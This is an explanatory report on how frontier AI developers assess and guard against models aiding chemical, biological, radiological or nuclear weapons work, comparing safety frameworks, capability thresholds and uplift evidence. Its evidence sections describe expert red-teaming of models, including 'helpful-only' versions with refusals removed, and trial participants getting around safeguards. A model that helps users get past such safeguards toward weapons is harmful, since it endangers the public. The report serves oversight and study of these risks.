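# How frontier AI developers handle the risk that their models help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

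## What does it mean to treat weapons misuse as a standing concern?

Governments and armed forces use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for weapons that can kill or contaminate on a scale that conventional arms rarely reach. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also used the term. A model that helps a student with a laboratory procedure may also help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies now publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they test whether their models could give such help and what they do when they find that one could.

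### Why four kinds of weapon share one label

The obstacles to making these weapons differ by type. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce and which those states guard closely. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and getting the material is a main obstacle there too. Knowledge and practical skill matter more for chemical and biological weapons, and a language model can supply some of both. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that models can already troubleshoot laboratory errors and convey some of the know-how that people normally learn through lab work. It also reported that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder novices.

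Developers group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together because of the harm they could cause. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the reasoning. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the Forum's criteria, a risk belongs in a safety framework when the model adds something that existing tools do not, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and the damage could be sudden or irreversible. All four kinds of weapon can meet these criteria. The Forum is particularly worried that AI could give people with few resources an ability that only a small number of well-resourced actors had before.

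Developers differ in which of the four kinds of weapon they cover. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the weapons each of twelve companies had in scope. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA named all four kinds. OpenAI and Meta named only biological and chemical weapons, Naver gave "biochemical weaponization" as an example, G42 and Magic named only biological weapons, and Cohere named none. OpenAI's first framework covered all four, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a single weapons category, "Biological and Chemical". Anthropic's two present thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, also cover only chemical and biological weapons. Most of the published evidence therefore concerns biology, and some of it chemistry, so it is a mistake to read a finding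 about one kind of weapon as a finding about all four.

### The basic terms, and one model from test to release

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. When announcing its first framework, Anthropic (2023) distinguished this from the risk that a model causes destruction by acting on its own, against its designers' intentions. The two risks call for different protections. To protect against misuse, the developer has to consider who is asking and what the model will answer.

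Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available tools alone. To measure it, researchers give one group access to a model and another group access to, for example, only the internet, then compare how well they do. Such a trial is very hard to run lawfully on an actual weapon, so researchers often use what Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks, such as culturing harmless bacteria.

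Any figure for uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic, as of 2025, with those of 2023, whereas Meta counts only outcomes that nobody could reach with existing tools, including other companies' models. Meta's approach measures marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this approach allows "risk creep", in which a series of models may each add too little risk to matter alone but together add a lot. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but may put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less careful.

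The threat actor is the person or group the developer imagines misusing its model. Frameworks commonly distinguish novices, experts and state programmes. A novice in these documents usually has some technical background. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's 2025 policy gave an undergraduate science degree as its example. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field. A state programme has money and teams of experts. The distinction matters because help that is decisive for a novice may be useless to an expert, while an expert could use a stronger model to attempt something new.

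A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the framework calls for stronger protections, known as safeguards. Some safeguards limit how the model can be used. For example, a safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and blocks those on a prohibited subject. Other safeguards protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier.

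Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how thresholds, testing and protections work together. Anthropic's policy already contained a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-release tests gave no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show it had. The company therefore released the model under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, which included classifiers that screened both questions and answers to block certain subjects, and tighter security around the model's weights.

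OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions that year. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert. So all three companies introduced their first strong safeguards because tests had not ruled out that a novice could build a weapon with one of these models. Nobody had shown that a novice could, and much of the later argument is about that missing evidence.

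### Five marks of a standing concern

A company could handle this risk with a one-off review before launch, bringing in specialists to test the model and then making a decision. That is reasonable for a product whose properties don't change.

Developers gave several reasons why AI models are different. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that general progress is predictable but that nobody can say when a model will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one (Amodei, 2023). He compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a new and dangerous power. A model's abilities can also grow after training, as engineers fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Testers may also underestimate a model and find out only after release. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned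 to respond in that case by no longer offering the model to new customers and checking whether existing uses posed a serious risk.

A concern is a standing one, as the term is used here, when a developer has:

1. a written policy that outlasts any single launch;
2. a permanent budget and staff for the work;
3. a calendar of tests;
4. a named person who can hold a release;
5. regular public reporting.

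Anthropic's 2023 policy is a useful first example because it came before the others. The policy was in writing, and the board of directors had to approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic committed to testing its models during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. It set its tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. Amodei estimated that available computation grows eightfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase from computing power alone takes about eight months, which suggests that the three-month rule would usually trigger a test first.

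Public statements about money and staff are less specific. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and Amodei said that teams such as security and red teaming (people who attack a system to find its faults) had greatly increased their hiring, but neither statement included a budget.

The fourth mark is only partly present. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to make sure the company kept its commitments and report every quarter to the board and the Trust, including on any shortcomings. The clause that creates the post does not mention a power to stop a launch. Without that power, the officer could report a breach but might not be able to prevent it, which matters most in the week before a release.

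Anthropic initially committed to publishing test results after release "where possible". The third version of its policy, from February 2026, goes further by requiring the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026).

### How the practice spread, 2023 to 2025

The idea came from outside the companies, from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR. They were developing it in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year, writing that its commitments followed the spirit of their framework and thanking ARC Evals for advice. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind came next with its Frontier Safety Framework, and by August 2024 METR had three policies to compare. Anthropic has since claimed some credit for the other two. The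 order of events fits that claim, but all three companies were also under the same pressure from governments and researchers.

Governments then made it a general expectation. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories also agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work, and to be suitably open with outsiders.

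Four more companies signed later, making twenty. METR's survey listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the remaining eight signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing similar.

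Publishing a framework does not mean having all five marks. METR checked the twelve documents for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Measures to limit misuse of released models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
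| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts cover only what companies wrote down, so they don't show what the companies did. Three of the twelve had no capability threshold, and without one it is hard to say what a test result should lead to. None of METR's nine elements concerns money or staff, so the survey doesn't cover the second mark.

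The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a security incident and a finding that its upcoming model might have reached the Critical level in cyber capability.

### The question in dispute

Permanent safeguards against weapons misuse raise the questions of whether the evidence was good enough to justify them and what their drawbacks are. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

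The Frontier Model Forum's answer is that frameworks are conditional. A company adds safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, and so avoids spending money on protections before it needs them. This argument has some merit, but it applies only to the safeguards. A company has to test continually to learn whether a model has reached a threshold, so from the first day it bears the cost of testers, their laboratory partners and the people who judge the results.

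The thresholds have not given clear signals either. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a convincing case that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to help resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the companies relied too heavily on thin evidence, while a defender can reply that this uncertainty makes continuous testing more necessary, since no single review could have settled the question.

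Figures on cost are scarce. Amodei spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time for three months on the first policy, and one of his co-founders spent half of theirs. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as "reasonable" for the company, without giving a sum. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's figure of roughly 20 per cent extra computing for a new form of monitoring, now compulsory in its most capable training runs. Delay costs money as well, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) records a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. Both OpenAI examples concern cyber risk and the control of models in training, so they show how large such costs can get but don't measure the cost of CBRN work. Safeguards can also affect people outside the companies. Bengio and colleagues note that abilities useful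 in weapons development are often the same ones that medical researchers want, so a filter that blocks weapons work will sometimes block medical research.

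## At what capability do the developers' policies call for action?

A capability threshold for weapons is usually only a sentence or two long. To apply one, a company must decide whom the model would help, how much help counts, which weapons are in scope, and what to compare the help with. Two companies that differ on only one of these can reach different decisions about the same model.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons and people with basic training, and a higher one for new weapons and people with expert skills. Google DeepMind separates its levels by the scale of the harm.

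### Known weapons and people with basic training

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, currently defines the CB-1 threshold. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

OpenAI's similar level, High, covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual assistance" here means help beyond what novices could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

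CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, but High covers only creating it. A model that could guide a novice through production but couldn't help with deployment would meet the description of High, while Anthropic could argue that it fell short of CB-1.

The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it counts help that the chatbots of 2023 could already give, which a company measuring from 2023 would leave out. Anthropic's current text for CB-1 names no year, although a footnote to CB-2 gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

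The companies also define the harm differently. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats as one example, and sets no figure.

Both companies take similar measures at the lower threshold. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but says it cannot guarantee they will work against attackers who keep adapting.

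### Google's levels of harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets a single Critical Capability Level for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches this level, called "CBRN uplift level 1", when it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in certain reference scenarios and so adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. Suppose one model raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000, and another raises the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by one in ten. Each adds 100 expected deaths. A threshold based on expected harm can therefore cover a model that makes a very deadly attack only slightly more likely, if someone can estimate the probabilities. Google's framework does not describe the reference scenarios,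 put a number on "severe" or define a medium-resourced actor, so an outsider can't repeat the judgement.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower level, which Google calls a Tracked Capability Level. It involves the same actors and scenarios but applies when a model creates a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe" harm. Google must apply safeguards and assess the remaining risk before it releases a model at this level to the public. At the Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, a reasoned and checkable argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

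Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical Capability Level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if the company judges that the model is still far from the level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

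### New weapons and expert teams

The higher thresholds are about people who already have training and money. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out all the engineering or synthesis for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

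CB-2 is narrower. A model reaches it if it enables a well-resourced team to take a new chemical or biological weapon from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that there are "hundreds" of such specialists and says that the weapon's consequences should be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

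| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | Help that counts | Weapon or harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Taking the place of a world-leading specialist | New chemical or biological weapons, with effects like COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
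| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a threat | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert, or doing all the work unaided | A highly dangerous new threat; for the unaided route, a regulated or new biological one | None in the threshold itself |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in reference scenarios | CBRN attacks with significant harm | No generative AI |
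| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in reference scenarios | CBRN harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

Developers also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI says that if a model reaches Critical, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early. It recommends that the whole industry guard the weights of such models at roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but does not commit to doing so alone.

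Four other companies set different criteria in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards one of the catastrophic scenarios it listed, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. Amazon's threshold was expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Microsoft graded models from low to critical. xAI instead set a behavioural target, that its models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

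### The change to CB-2 in May 2026

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026, three months after version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team towards a novel weapon. The model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to such weapons.

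A hypothetical case shows the difference. A group has several million dollars and five scientists with recent doctorates, but no world-leading specialist. The model it uses finds relevant papers, catches mistakes in the group's plans and halves the time most of the work takes. But at one stage the group has to make a choice that only a few hundred people in the world are qualified to make, and the model's advice is no better than a guess. The project stalls until the group recruits a specialist.

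This model meets the threshold under the old wording, because halving most of the work is significant help on any ordinary reading. The new wording excludes it, because the team still needs the specialist to get from design to deployment. A later model that could reliably make the difficult choice would meet the threshold under either wording.

Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The argument for this is sensible. If these projects are held back by a lack of rare expertise, saving a team time on everything else does not remove that obstacle. "Significantly help" is also so broad that a good general research assistant might meet it. If every strong model crosses a threshold, the company can no longer use that threshold to identify the models that need more protection.

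The obvious criticism is that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. A threshold set in advance is meant to bind the company later, when keeping to it has become inconvenient. A company that makes the threshold harder to meet at that point benefits from the change, whatever its motive. Anthropic could have weakened this criticism by publishing how its current models compared with both wordings on the day of the change. The changelog records the revision but contains no such comparison.

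The new wording can also miss a model that greatly increases the risk without replacing a specialist. Suppose the group in the example would have a 1 per cent chance of success without the model and a 5 per cent chance with it. The model makes a catastrophe five times as likely, but it has not taken the specialist's place, since the group would still fail 19 times out of 20. A threshold based on expected harm, such as Google's, might cover this model. So might Meta's pair of levels, because Meta treated significant uplift and full enablement as separate steps with separate consequences. Anthropic could have kept its old wording as an intermediate level and added the new one above it.

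After the change, a model that falls between the two wordings of CB-2 still gets the CB-1 protections if it has crossed the CB-1 threshold, but those protections do not extend to a wider set of uses. Some of those uses would probably be legitimate research, so the narrower definition may keep some scientists' work from being blocked. Anthropic does not give this as a reason, but it would be a fair one to debate openly.

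### What happened to nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". The later thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, don't mention nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or state programmes. In a footnote on CB-2's well-resourced team, the company says it is concentrating on the kinds of team that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. The later policy gives no reason for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons.

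Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that automate the work of large research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. It lists weapons development among those fields, so the threshold could cover these weapons too. For this threshold, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI explained why it was moving nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and regular tests, and into the "Research Categories", where it is still working out how to assess the risk. OpenAI acknowledges that basic information about the design of nuclear weapons is public. But it argues that building a working one takes a great deal of classified expertise, along with fissile material and specialised equipment, and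 that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. To count as a Tracked Category, a risk must be both plausible and measurable. The physical obstacles bear on whether the risk is plausible and the secrecy on whether it is measurable, although OpenAI does not make these links explicitly.

This argument is good for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological ones, which need neither fissile material nor a working warhead. OpenAI says its nuclear research also informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it puts nuclear risk first because the harm would probably be much greater. That explains the priority, but not why radiological weapons have no threshold.

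After the move, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building these weapons, and tests whether they do. If it found that a model could meaningfully help somebody create a radiological threat, or speed up work on a nuclear one without detection, it plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. For these weapons, however, no agreed level of ability triggers a decision.

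OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a "CBRN" heading but no nuclear threshold. Its definition of the risk includes all four kinds of weapon. The first of its three CBRN tiers is for models that offer little beyond public information or give minor help to experts. The second and third repeat the text of the High and Critical thresholds, and name only biological and chemical threats. The document restates the company's reasons for treating radiological and nuclear threats separately.

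Of the three developers, only Google formally includes all four kinds of weapon in its CBRN level. The reference scenarios are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell how much attention it gives to each kind.

### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement by 1 December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the "foundation" of its approach when introducing its governance document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the day news of the rewrite broke, still referred to the existing Critical threshold when discussing its upcoming model, Astra. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold for cyber capability.

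OpenAI has since changed its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards under the 2025 framework, may still review these decisions. The changes do not alter what High and Critical mean for biological and chemical weapons, so the April 2025 definitions still appear to be in force.

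The delay matters more for Critical than for High. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra then reached Critical in cyber capability before the update was finished. The 2025 text does not specify which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical for biology and chemistry. If a model reached Critical in that category tomorrow, OpenAI would have to pause development while it worked out the safeguards, or break its own rule.

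### Why none of the weapons thresholds is a measured quantity

The Frontier Model Forum's criteria help explain why companies wrote biological thresholds in this form. CB-1 and High closely match the Forum's worry about dangerous abilities reaching people with few resources, because a novice gains an ability that used to require training. CB-2 matches it less well, because the team already has money and scientists, and the model supplies the judgement of a few hundred specialists. The criteria indicate what to look for but do not set a number at which a biological risk becomes unacceptable.

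The companies have not supplied one either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the definition of High leaves unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices to create a weapon or all of them. In a population of a million people with the right basic background, 0.01 per cent is a hundred people. A model that could help only those hundred would be alarming, yet it would look harmless in a trial with a few dozen participants, since most likely none of them would succeed. CB-1 also does not say what share of people with basic backgrounds a model must help.

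OpenAI runs automated tests before each release and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. But the tests measure stand-ins for the real ability, such as answering questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI says that some of them can help to rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that a high score does not prove a model has reached it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how good the tests were. Because biological weapons could do more harm, OpenAI concentrates on biology and uses the results as an indicator for the whole category, so a model that is unusually strong in chemistry could go unnoticed.

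Google likewise admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance, but dropped that approach in October 2024 on the grounds that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its staff now have to argue from the available evidence. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

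Adding a figure for the harm would not fix this. OpenAI's governance document uses a legal definition of severe harm that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's figures are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the capability thresholds in the two documents have the same wording. The figure helps determine which risks the company worries about, but a tester cannot use it to work out how capable a model must be to cause that much harm.

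Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that even numerical criteria can be hard to apply. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another way involves a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Both are far more specific than anything in CB-1 or CB-2, and the company can observe its own research directly, whereas it can't observe the outcome at all with weapons. Anthropic still revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

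xAI's target of one in 20 is a measured quantity, but it records how often a model with its safeguards on answers questions that it should refuse. A model could meet the target and still be capable of giving dangerous help to anyone who got around the safeguards.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, OpenAI suggested that developers base shared thresholds for general AI capability on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Developers could calculate it much more easily than they could estimate the chance that a novice builds a weapon. However, a weapons threshold based on perplexity would be open to Amodei's objection that general progress does not show when a model will acquire a particular dangerous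 skill.

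## What evidence is there that models help people towards such weapons?

Evidence on how much models help is indirect because lawful trials cannot use actual weapons. Researchers test what a model knows, have experts probe it for dangerous answers, give people problems to solve on paper or on a computer with its help, or watch them do safe laboratory work that needs similar skills. Each of these methods is closer than the one before to what an attacker would have to do, but also takes longer. Real attempts at misuse, such as those Anthropic reported in 2026, according to WDBO, show that somebody wanted help but not how much difference the model made.

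### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of multiple-choice questions, with images, about practical problems in virology. Human experts score about 22 per cent. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent. The same model also beat the human baseline on all four tasks that Anthropic took from LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests. Those tasks cover reading figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning work.

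Anthropic also gives its models longer virology tasks to complete without human help, from designing a workflow to writing the laboratory protocols. On one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 out of 1, above the 0.8 threshold Anthropic had set for when a model might need ASL-3 protections. The older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.64.

Such tests measure what a model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge to a written problem, but not how well a person can use the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The tests also leave out manual skill. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and doing, such as how to judge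 by eye whether cells are healthy.

When models did worse than experts on these questions, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to bring a novice up to an expert's level. Models now beat experts on most of the tests, which puts them in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity", where a pass shows neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Passing a driving theory test similarly doesn't show that somebody can drive.

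Anthropic's decisions suggest that passing a test is weak evidence of real danger. All its models outscored the virologists, including Sonnet 4, but Anthropic released that model under its ordinary protections because it could still rule out the need for the stricter ASL-3 ones. It now reports the virology score only to follow the trend. The company finds it hard to estimate real danger from strong test results because it doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

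### Red teaming by experts

In expert red teaming, specialists hold long conversations with a model and judge how far it could help with a weapon. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing Claude Opus 4 this way, in its standard form and in a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. They reported a substantially higher risk in some parts of the route to a biological weapon, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. With Sonnet 4, they saw some improvement over earlier models, but not enough to increase the harm.

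An expert red teamer can notice things that an automated test would miss, such as confident advice that would ruin the whole project. But there is usually nothing to compare the result with, so nobody knows how far the same expert would have got with a search engine. Experts can also steer the conversation and correct mistakes in ways that a novice can't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) accepts that red teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but argues that it can't establish whether a model systematically helps non-experts.

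### Trials on paper and on a computer

An uplift trial adds the missing comparison between people who have a model and people who don't. Ideally, the judges don't know who had a model.

Early trials found little evidence that models help. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a model. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the plans did not differ significantly in viability. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 experts and 50 students, also in 2024, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

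Anthropic's later trial produced a larger effect. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, 1.7 times as much, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Both models had their safeguards removed.

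Anthropic had set 2.8 times, or a score of 70 per cent, as the level that would indicate a need for ASL-3. Opus 4 scored lower, but 70 per cent was well within its 13-point margin of error. Gupta and colleagues put the size of each group at eight to ten people, which helps to explain the wide margin.

A group could also more than double its score without becoming any more able to carry out the plan, because a single error can make a mostly correct plan fail completely. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It now reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 protections, since any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets them anyway. That is a sensible use of money for deciding on safeguards, but it means the published uplift figure comes from a model that Anthropic has since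 surpassed.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues report the broadest trial on tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tasks. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding or problem-solving task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those working with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

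Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the ratio of successes to failures. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent.

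On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet alone and 28 per cent with models, while experts without models scored 22 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent with the internet alone and 41 per cent with models, while experts scored 31 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but scored lower on the fourth, which was about molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

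Models showed no benefit on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which people with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper explaining the method, so participants mostly had to interpret it rather than find it. If that explains the result, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right information quickly.

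The study is good evidence that models help untrained people answer hard biology questions. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a wider population, because most of the test scores come from the ten people without scientific backgrounds. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, and were probably better at using them than an ordinary beginner. Even with models, participants were wrong more than four times in five on average. When they reported being 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time. On many tests, the best model working alone scored higher than people using models, so participants were not getting all they could from the models.

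Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty with safeguards. That figure counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, whether or not they had got past a safeguard. Some of the test questions may not have triggered one.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help people do the physical laboratory work. Their trial ran from June to August 2025 and was the largest of its kind, as earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial at a cost of $1.9 million, with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum.

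The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

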